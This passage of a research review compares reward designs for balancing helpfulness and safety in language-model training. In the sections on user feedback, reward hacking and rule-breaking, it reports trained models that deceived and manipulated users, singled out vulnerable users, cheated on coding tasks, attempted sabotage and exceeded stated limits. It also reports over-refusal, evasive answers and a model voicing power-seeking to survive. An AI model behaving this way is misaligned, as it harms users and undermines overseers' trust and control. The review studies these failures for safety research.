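The safe-completion experiments are the main evidence on a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety. Yuan and colleagues compared it with refusal training, in which the reward depends on whether the assistant was right to refuse. For a controlled comparison, they trained two models in the same way as OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and data for other skills. The models differed in the safety reward and in the supervised examples that came before it. The safe-completion examples taught the model to answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse and offer alternatives.

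Automatic graders rated four responses from each model to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intention is unclear, and the two models were about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts. The safe-completion model's safe responses were also more helpful, slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious prompts.

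The scale partly explains that last gain. A bare refusal scored 1, a refusal with safety education scored 2, and a response with useful alternatives scored 3. The safe-completion model's reward gave credit for the same things, so a higher score was almost guaranteed if training worked at all. The scale doesn't measure whether users value the alternatives. The researchers also recruited outside reviewers to compare the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of responses without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

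| Model | Responses rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion) | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers found the safe-completion models considerably more helpful and slightly safer. They also preferred these models' responses when asked which better balanced helping and avoiding harm. The share of responses in the worst safety category fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

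The second pair is closer to what the public used, but it provides much weaker evidence about the effect of the reward. The automatic graders scored GPT-5 Thinking as safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. The controlled pair showed no such gain on malicious prompts. GPT-5 also had a different architecture, different training data and greater overall ability, any of which could account for the difference.

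### How bad the remaining failures were

Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model sort the unsafe responses into four levels of harm, based on how bad the result could be and how likely it was. A simple count wouldn't distinguish a vague hint from a complete recipe. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe responses were less harmful. The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risks, where 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

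On the same prompts, the controlled pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. In one group, malicious requests for illicit help, it gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the refusal-trained model. The researchers argue that these extra failures were probably of low severity. One would expect this error from an assistant that has learned to give partial answers, since some of them will reveal a little too much.

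The experiment doesn't show that multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores works better than adding them, because it included no model trained on a sum. It compared refusal training, which rewards a decision about the prompt, with safe-completion training, which scores the content of the answer and gives partial credit for minor violations. A weighted sum of the same two scores would also have penalised serious violations more than minor ones, and it might have produced the same milder failures. To test whether multiplying helps, OpenAI would have had to train a third model on h + ws, with the same graders and supervised examples and several values of w.

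The results fit the prediction that a product favours partial answers, like answer C in the three-answer example. But the supervised examples had already taught the model to give such answers, so the reward may only have preserved and refined that behaviour.

### Training separately and merging afterwards

Rewarded Soups, which Rame and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a version of the parameter averaging mentioned in the background section. The merged model's parameters are

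θ = wθ_h + (1 − w)θ_s

where θ_h are the parameters of the helpfulness model, θ_s those of the safety model, and w can be any number from 0 to 1. Changing w takes seconds and needs no retraining.

Merging is more closely related to a weighted sum than it looks. Suppose each model has reached the optimum of KL-penalised training, so that log π_h = log π₀ + h/β and log π_s = log π₀ + s/β, apart from constants. If small changes in the parameters alter these logarithms in proportion, averaging the parameters also averages the logarithms, and the merged policy satisfies

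log π = log π₀ + [wh + (1 − w)s]/β + constant

This is exactly the optimum for the weighted sum wh + (1 − w)s. An ideal merged model would therefore have as much difficulty giving the partial answer C to the risky request as a model trained on the weighted sum. In real networks the proportionality holds only roughly, which may be why merged models in earlier experiments did worse than directly trained ones at some weights.

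Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained four models instead of two. They used DPO on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then swapped the preferred and rejected responses to train an unhelpful model and a harmful one. The difference between the helpful and unhelpful models' parameters is the helpfulness vector φ_h, and the safety vector φ_s comes from the harmless and harmful models in the same way. The final assistant is

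θ = θ₀ + η_h φ_h + η_s φ_s

where θ₀ is the starting model and the developer can change η_h and η_s after training. Both were 1 in the main experiments. Using the opposites helped: with Llama 3.1 8B, the harmlessness score was 3.25 with full vectors and 1.27 when the researchers added only the changes from the helpful and harmless models. Part of this gain may simply reflect a larger step away from the starting model, since a vector between two opposite models is longer than one from the starting model to either of them.

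They compared the method with Rewarded Soups, Safe RLHF and two forms of DPO that learn from one combined preference. BFPO uses a single ranking that covers both objectives. Under "safety first", the more helpful response is preferred if both are safe, and otherwise the less harmful one is. The table gives GPT-4o's scores for the assistants built on Llama 3.1 8B, where higher is better. The last column is the share of questions refused on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that an assistant has no reason to refuse.

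| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2 |
| One ranking (BFPO) | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5 |
| One preference, safety first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7 |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1 |

Assistants trained on one combined preference were much less harmless than the rest, even when the labels prioritized safety. This agrees with the Safe RLHF experiment on overall preferences. It also removes one doubt about that experiment, because reinforcement learning does not explain the difference here. Preference vectors and the combined-preference methods all use DPO.

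The DPO version's lower refusal rate came from the training algorithm and its settings, not from merging. When Liang and colleagues built their vectors from models trained with PPO, the Llama assistant refused 69.8% of the factual questions, far more than Safe RLHF or Rewarded Soups did. In this experiment, switching between DPO and PPO changed over-refusal more than switching between Rewarded Soups and Safe RLHF.

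People who ranked the assistants' answers broadly agreed with GPT-4o. On helpfulness, preference vectors won 77.5% of comparisons, Rewarded Soups 38.4% and Safe RLHF 31.8%. On harmlessness, Rewarded Soups won 58.6%, Safe RLHF 55.0% and preference vectors 52.2%. The sample was small, with ten sets of ten questions.

The experiments also show that an adaptive multiplier does not guarantee a balanced assistant. On a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, Safe RLHF scored 8.47 for harmlessness but only 3.40 for helpfulness, the lowest helpfulness score of any method on that model. On Llama 3.1 8B, it came second for helpfulness. The multiplier responds only to the cost score, so it can keep a policy within the safety limit even when the answers have become useless.

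Adding vectors for emotional support and honesty to those for helpfulness and safety improved Llama 3.2 3B on both new objectives, but lowered its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67 and its helpfulness score from 1.39 to 1.01. All four scores were still above the starting model's. A developer who adds objectives this way would need to check safety again each time and perhaps raise η_s.

### What the comparisons leave open

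Research since Safe RLHF has often used its multiplier as a baseline. Liang and colleagues, Pandit and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all did so, but none of their main comparisons included a weighted sum with a carefully tuned fixed weight, so their results neither confirm nor overturn the original test of seven weights. Wang and colleagues' test against nine weights is an exception, though its measure favoured their own method.

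The evidence for rewarding safety is firmer than the evidence on how to combine it with helpfulness. On dangerous requests, the OpenAI assistant trained only for helpfulness failed far more often than either assistant whose reward included safety. The table lists what each group of researchers changed, because few of the differences between assistants come from the reward rule alone.

| Comparison | What differed | What stayed the same | What the researchers measured |
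|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, choice of weight | Seven fixed weights or a multiplier | Starting model; helpfulness and cost scores | GPT-4's preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Safe RLHF, choice of labels | One overall preference or two separate ones; number of scoring models; use of a multiplier | Starting model; first-round responses | Agreement between labellers; GPT-4's preferences |
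| Rule-based rewards | Helpfulness alone, one mixed reward model, or helpfulness plus rules; supervised examples and some prompts | Model size; helpfulness data; PPO | Disallowed content and over-refusal, judged by people and by graders |
| Safe-completion, controlled pair | Refusal reward or helpfulness times safety; supervised examples | Architecture; amount of safety training; other training data | Safety, helpfulness and severity of harm |
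| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Safety training, architecture, data and overall ability | Test prompts and graders | Safety, helpfulness and severity of harm |
| Preference vectors | Stage at which the objectives combine; DPO or PPO | Starting models; source of comparisons | GPT-4o's scores, human rankings and refusals of harmless questions |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty or multiplier; cost model | The rest of Safe RLHF's policy training | Human preferences, jailbreaks and XSTest |

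## Studies of training on one reward with safety measured afterwards

OpenAI's helpfulness-only assistants became safer during reinforcement learning but still failed on many dangerous requests. Other researchers have trained models on a different kind of single reward, such as correct answers in mathematics or votes in a simulated election, and measured safety afterwards. Some found that the models stayed safe, and others found that they became less safe within a few rounds of training. The difference depends largely on whether an unsafe answer could earn more reward than a safe one.

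### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the correctness reward described in the background section to train a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that this narrow reward can improve a model's reasoning without weakening its safety.

Their theory assumes that each response follows one of a finite number of token paths, or patterns of generation. The path determines how likely the response is to be correct and to be safe. The change in average safety follows the covariance formula from the theory sections. If correctness and safety are statistically independent across paths, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same. If they are not, the change is at most √χ², where χ² is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the starting model.

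This bound offers little protection at the settings Cho and colleagues used. For their 7-billion-parameter models, β was 0.0001, so the optimal policy gives almost all its probability to correct answers. If half of the starting model's answers to a problem were correct, training would double the probability of each correct answer. The bound would then be 1, which allows any change in a safety score that runs from 0 to 1. If 90% were correct, the bound would be 0.33.

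Independence is easier to defend for dangerous requests, which matter most for safety. No response to a request for hate speech solves a mathematics problem, so every response earns the same reward and the theorem predicts no change. However, the theorem treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on mathematics could therefore change the model's answers to dangerous requests even though the reward never scores them. Only an experiment can show how large this effect is.

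Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. They also tested two models trained on mathematics by supervised fine-tuning. The 1,418 harmful prompts, drawn from five sets, covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and other dangers. As measured by a classifier, RLVR reduced the share of harmful responses by an average of 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1), while supervised fine-tuning increased it by 24.8 points.

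The average hides a difference between models. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics, GRPO | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
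| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

The improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to most of the prompts before training. The other four RLVR runs slightly raised the rate of harmful responses. The largest rise, 5.8 points, was in the model that was safest at the start, and is too large to be sampling error. On the other four sets, the same model's rate changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction. The results therefore do not fully support the paper's title. RLVR did little harm to safety on these tests, but it did not reliably preserve the safety of a model that was already fairly safe.

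The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is also hard to interpret because the two methods changed the models by very different amounts. RLVR raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the two supervised models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. RLVR might have reduced safety more if training had continued until its gains were that large. Qwen2.5-7B is a fairer test. RLVR raised its score on MATH500, another mathematics benchmark, from 64.6% to 78.2% and its rate of harmful responses by only 2.1 points. But this model had no prior instruction training, so it probably had less safety to lose.

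### The missing reward for admitting ignorance

Safety involves more than refusing dangerous requests. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that rewarding models for correct answers can also make them less willing to admit ignorance, worse at judging how likely they are to be right, and easier to attack.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise gives a reason to expect the loss of abstention, because guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance. A guess with a 5% chance of being right receives 0.05 on average, while admitting ignorance receives 0. A developer could subtract a penalty c for each wrong answer. An answer with probability q of being correct would then receive q − c(1 − q) on average, which is more than zero only if q is above c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the model should answer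 only when it is more likely right than wrong. This penalty adds a second term to the reward, as the penalty for sycophancy did. Tu and colleagues likewise recommend rewards that combine correctness with calibrated abstention and support from sources.

The table shows how many factual questions each model left unanswered and its accuracy on the questions that all models in its family attempted. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is perfect. The three families had different numbers of questions, so the first column is comparable only within a family.

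| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| 14B, supervised reasoning training | 102 | 10.5 | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| 32B, supervised reasoning training | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
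| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

The reasoning models tried to answer nearly every question, and at 14 and 32 billion parameters they were no more accurate on the shared questions. One instruction-tuned model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while its reasoning version left fewer than 100. Users who would have been told "I don't know" instead get an answer that is usually wrong. However, most of the change was already present in the models with supervised reasoning training, and those with reinforcement learning were about the same. The reward for correct answers may encourage guessing, but it can't be the main cause of the change in these two families.

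Calibration results varied across models. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning models were worse calibrated than the instruction-tuned model, while reinforcement learning barely changed calibration at 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate and much better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, though its accuracy was modest on the questions that only it attempted.

Tu and colleagues rely on other researchers' work for the third cost. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, and the cited studies report that attackers can jailbreak these models at high rates, succeeding more often with more attempts. Long chains can also reveal private information. The danger is greatest when users can read the chains, while hidden chains may help developers check what a model is doing. These problems come from long reasoning, which supervised training also produces, and Tu and colleagues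 say that the costs are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

Their findings are compatible with those of Cho and colleagues, because a model can refuse bomb-making requests as often as before and still become much more likely to invent an answer to a factual question.

### Rewarding users' approval

A user's approval is a much broader reward than a correct answer, and it can directly favour harmful responses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. In each round, they collected new conversations with the latest model and trained it to make highly rated responses more likely. They continued until user satisfaction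 stopped rising.

Other language models played the users in four kinds of scenario. Some users described a harmful desire, such as a temptation to take drugs, in a therapy-like conversation. Some asked for help with a booking that then failed because of a technical error. Some were unsure whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking. Others asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. The simulated users tended to approve when the assistant supported their wishes and to disapprove when it reported a failed booking.

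Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The assistant encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. Training on user feedback also greatly increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The initial safety training did not prevent any of this, even though the later training could produce new behaviour only by randomly sampling from a mostly harmless model.

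The assistant also learned to treat users differently. In the therapy scenarios, Williams and colleagues made only some users willing to reward harmful encouragement, and described those users in ways that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It would therefore look safe to a developer who checked only the average conversation. A small minority is enough because the covariance rule applies to each prompt separately. If the model can tell from the conversation which users reward harm, approval from the other 98% does not discourage it from encouraging harmful behaviour in those users.

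Williams and colleagues added safety data during training. They took harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic and the Safe RLHF project, and used the preferred responses as positive examples and the rejected ones as negative examples. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

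This result shows the limits of adding safety examples to the training data, but it does not test a weighted sum. The safety examples came from different conversations, so the model could learn to behave well in those while still seeking approval in the therapy scenarios. A weighted sum would combine a safety score with the user's approval for each therapy response, so a low safety score could offset high approval. The researchers came closer to this when they used another language model to identify harmful conversations and removed them from the training data. Filtering reduced harmful behaviour in many cases, but in some scenarios the assistant learned subtler manipulation instead. The benefit of a safety score therefore depends on whether it detects the harm that the main reward encourages.

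Williams and colleagues also checked whether public tests of sycophancy and toxicity would have revealed the problem. Training on user feedback often had little effect on the scores, and when only 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model scored no worse than the original. They recommend inspecting responses to the kinds of prompts used in training, because that is where the behaviour developed.

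The study's main weakness is that its users are simulated. Williams and colleagues admit that the scenario about risky choices is unrealistic because users who take the harmful action then have a good experience and rate the assistant highly. They argue that the results still matter if even a small fraction of real users give such feedback. The experiments are better evidence that this kind of reward can produce targeted harm than of how often it would do so in a deployed assistant.

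### Rewarding sales, votes and engagement

Companies may also train models to win customers or voters, who have no particular reason to reward harm. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instructed models to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news events. Twenty simulated people with different personalities then chose which of two versions of each message they preferred.

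El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two methods. The first trained the models to copy the messages that most of the audience preferred. The second, called text feedback, also trained them to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. Both methods used one pass through data based on 1,024 products, candidates or news articles. They then generated messages for another 1,024 of each and used GPT-4o to check them for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

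| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the increases were small, and relative figures make them look larger. For example, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40%, from about 9 pitches before training to 13 afterwards, which could easily be chance. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49. Populism is also a doubtful measure of harm, since an "us versus them" campaign statement need not be false or dangerous.

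The gains in popularity were modest too. Against its original version, the trained Qwen model won 50.5% of comparisons in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. For Llama, the figures were 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. The abstract reports a 4.9-point gain in votes alongside a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the increase from a Qwen model trained by the other method. El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, so at least some of the gain carried over from the simulation.

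The audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions or news articles behind them, so a false detail carried no penalty if it made a message more attractive. In one case, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In another, it raised a bombing's reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. However, Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation after training, so the same kind of reward can make one model safer and another less safe.

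### Rewards that rule-breaking can increase

Even a reward based on checkable results can favour unsafe behaviour if a model can earn it by cheating. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied this with coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on such tasks and then trained it to score well. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model acts through software tools. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

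In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) tested the effect of such rewards in a simpler setting and directly compared a dominant reward with a weighted sum. In one task, the model had to complete computing jobs using an external service. The instructions stated how many requests it could make, but its tools did not enforce the limit, and extra requests let it finish more work. Shen designed each task so that the model could meet its basic goal within the rules, but some way of breaking them earned more than any permitted strategy.

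Starting from Qwen3.5-4B, Shen trained one policy on the work completed and another on

R = task reward − λ × violation

where "violation" is 1 if the model broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and λ was 1. In theory, obeying the rules becomes the best strategy once λ is larger than the extra reward that the most profitable violation would bring. Each policy then made 48 attempts under the restricted limit and 48 with permission to use more requests. Work completed runs from 0 to 1.

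| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation, restricted limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Task completed without a violation, restricted limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work completed, restricted limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work completed, with permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward alone nearly tripled violations, while training on the weighted sum, which included a penalty, reduced them by more than two-thirds. The policy trained with the penalty did less work under the restricted request limit, but much of the other policy's extra work came from unauthorised requests. When both policies were allowed more requests, the penalty only slightly reduced the work done. This is unusually clear evidence that a safety term helps when the main reward favours violations.

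The task reward also raised the model's legitimate performance from 0.834 to 0.999. A developer who measured only the model's correct work would have considered the training run successful. In another task, software repair, training raised the reported score almost to its maximum while the model did less actual repair.

Shen also varied the share of tasks that rewarded rule-breaking. Early in training, the model committed profitable violations in 18.8% of restricted attempts when a quarter of the tasks rewarded them, and in 81.3% when every task did. But after 128 training updates, the model trained with the smaller share committed them 97.9% of the time. A safety test early in training could therefore have given a misleading result, even though the reward and the mixture of tasks stayed the same.

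Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break the rules only partly reversed the damage. When Shen used the penalty from the start, some of its benefit carried over to new tasks. On 32 tasks where the requirements for releasing a product changed mid-task, the policy trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the policy trained on the task reward alone. Both policies completed all the required work.

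These tasks suited the penalty better than an ordinary assistant's tasks would, because the instructions stated the rules and a program could detect every violation exactly. A learned harmlessness score would be less reliable. The model was also small, and Shen did not test whether larger models would show the same increase.

### One broad principle

An earlier experiment tested a single reward that was as broad as possible. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic had used a list of written principles to judge which responses were less harmful. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, replaced the list with variations on one idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

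Researchers had a language model compare pairs of responses to 97,706 questions, many of them about AI systems wanting power or self-preservation. The model chose by criteria such as which response someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. The researchers fitted one reward model to these choices, a second to the same choices plus an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness, and a third to helpfulness comparisons and the usual constitutional judgements of harm. They then trained a policy on each reward model for 500 steps, starting each time from the same 175-billion-parameter assistant, which had already received some training for helpfulness but none for harmlessness.

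Crowdworkers found the assistant trained on the broad principle and the helpfulness comparisons about as helpful as the standard constitutional one and nearly as harmless, although its reward model's training data included no examples of ordinary harmful requests. It was also much less likely to express a desire for power. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, the standard assistant suggested, among other things, building up its power. The assistant trained on the broad principle said it would not deceive or harm anyone merely to survive.

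When trained without the helpfulness comparisons, the assistant was as harmless as the standard one after about 250 steps, but then it became evasive. When asked the same question about survival, it said it was not designed to give such advice and suggested consulting human experts. Further training made it less and less helpful, even though being useful is presumably good for humanity. As with a reward for helpfulness alone, the objective with no score of its own suffered.

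The evasive assistant's safety depended on how it was measured. It scored as the most harmless of the three assistants when a model rated conversations for harmful content. But crowdworkers who compared its harmlessness with that of the other assistants rated it lower by the end of training, because they had been told to penalise evasive answers when neither response was harmful.

A broad principle also leaves its interpretation to the model that applies it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) highlights a concern from Kundu and colleagues' paper that the model will interpret "good for humanity" using its training data. This may favour viewpoints common in that data, in ways that are hard to detect before deployment. Kundu and colleagues found that specific principles gave finer control over particular harms. They also found that reward models based on the broad principle reliably detected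 most of the undesirable traits only at 175 billion parameters.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in the conditions that might determine whether safety survives. The table lists them by reward.

| Reward | Breadth | Could unsafe behaviour earn more? | Starting model | Extent of training | Safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in mathematics or code | Narrow | Not on the harmful prompts tested | Harmful on 10–63% of BeaverTails prompts | Small to large gains in mathematics | Slightly worse in most models; better in the least safe one |
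| Users' approval | Broad | Yes, with some users | Mostly harmless | Until approval stopped rising | Severe harm, sometimes to a targeted minority |
| Sales, votes and engagement | Broad | Sometimes | Low rates of most problems | One pass through the data | Mostly small increases in harm |
| Coding tasks that allow cheating | Narrow | Yes | Pretrained, with information about cheating | Until it learned to cheat | Misbehaviour beyond the coding tasks |
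| Work completed under a limit | Narrow | Yes, by design | Broke rules in 27% of attempts | At several stages | Violations in 75% of attempts, and more with further training |
| The good of humanity | Broad | No | Trained only for helpfulness | 500 steps | Safer, but evasive without helpfulness data |

The covariance rule implies that safety depends on whether unsafe behaviour could earn more on the training prompts, and this predicts the results better than the reward's breadth does. A narrow reward left safety almost unchanged in the mathematics experiments but greatly increased violations in Shen's. A broad reward improved safety when it represented the good of humanity but damaged it when it represented users' approval. Cho and colleagues similarly say that safety survives if the reward is largely unrelated to unsafe responses. They attribute this to verifiable rewards, but violations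 rose in Shen's experiments even though the reward was verifiable and accurately measured real work.

The starting model also matters. Earlier safety training did not stop the Llama assistant from learning to manipulate users, because the few harmful responses it produced kept receiving higher rewards. In the mathematics experiments, a model that initially answered 63% of dangerous requests harmfully had much more room to improve than one that did so 10% of the time, and including it made the average look better.

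Shen's experiments show most directly that longer training can change the result. They are also a reason for caution about Cho and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, because its training run barely improved its mathematics and can't show what a much longer run would do. Still, longer training need not harm safety if unsafe responses earn no advantage. The Qwen2.5-7B run greatly improved the model's mathematics with only a slight rise in harmful responses.

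The researchers also tested for failures on different kinds of task. Cho and colleagues used dangerous requests unrelated to the mathematics problems. Williams and colleagues, El and Zou, and Shen mainly used tasks like those they had trained their models on. When Williams and colleagues used general tests of sycophancy and toxicity instead, even their manipulative assistants often looked no worse than before. So a good result on unrelated harmful requests does not rule out failures within the trained task, and some of the apparent disagreement between the studies may come from the choice of test.

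Shen's work is the closest 2026 test of this explanation, but it does not replicate any of the earlier studies. A more direct test would start with one safety-trained model, reward it for correct code, vary only the share of tasks in which cheating earns the reward, and measure both cheating and harmful answers to unrelated requests throughout training.

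## Deployed assistants: what developers disclose about their reward mixes

Meta and DeepSeek have published the reward formulas they used to train widely released assistants. Neither company scored each response with a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, although DeepSeek's formula looks like one. OpenAI says it combines several weighted reward signals, and in 2025 it said a change to this mix was partly why an update made ChatGPT sycophantic.

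### Llama 2: a switch between two scores

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over a million comparisons of responses for its Llama 2 assistant. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, and Meta trained a reward model for each because it thought a single model would have trouble judging both. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the preferred response higher. The clearest pairs are those where annotators called one response significantly better.

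| Test comparisons | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Helpfulness, clearest pairs | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Safety, all pairs | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Safety, clearest pairs | 89.9 | 94.3 |

Meta's helpfulness model was almost as accurate on safety comparisons as its safety model. Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward models had done much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons. Meta's model probably did better because its training data included some safety comparisons. The safety model's data also included about 10% helpfulness comparisons, which helped most on pairs where both responses were safe, and these pairs made up 47% of Meta's safety data. Meta left out every pair in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

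During PPO training, Meta combined the two scores with a switch:

reward = safety score, if the prompt had a safety tag or the safety score was below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

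Safety was therefore the dominant reward on tagged prompts. On all other prompts, helpfulness was dominant, with a floor on the safety of each answer. With the scores from the three-answer example, the refusal B would get the highest reward if the risky request were tagged. If it were not tagged, the partial answer C would get the highest reward, as in the earlier example of a safety floor. Meta's real safety model may not have favoured bare refusals so strongly, because under Meta's guidelines answers were supposed to explain the risks and give further information where possible.

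The floor caught only some unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. On an untagged prompt, those responses would receive their full helpfulness score. The switch between scores can also rank an unsafe answer above a safe one. For example, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 would receive a reward of 0.14, while a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 would receive only 0.1. Any safe answer with a helpfulness score of at least 0.15 would still rank above the unsafe one.

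To test the effect of adding safety data, Meta trained six versions of the model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score from Meta's own reward models rose sharply, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. The model also refused more harmless prompts. The version trained on all the safety data wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

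The six versions differed in their data, not in how Meta combined the scores, so comparing them doesn't show whether a weighted sum would have caused more or less over-refusal. Llama 2's frequent refusals of harmless XSTest prompts don't show this either. Rewarding safety alone on tagged prompts may have contributed to them, but Meta also used context distillation. Meta generated answers with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained the model to give similar answers without the instruction. It found that this could cause false refusals when applied to harmless prompts, so it used the technique only on adversarial ones.

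Meta's repeated red-teaming makes the cause of the safety gains equally hard to identify. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, the number of prompts a tester could find per hour that drew a violating response from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Each round could add examples to both the supervised training data and the reward models' data.

### DeepSeek-R1: a sum across different kinds of prompt

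Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give more detail about DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, and the team clarified technical details and added safety information in response to reviewers.

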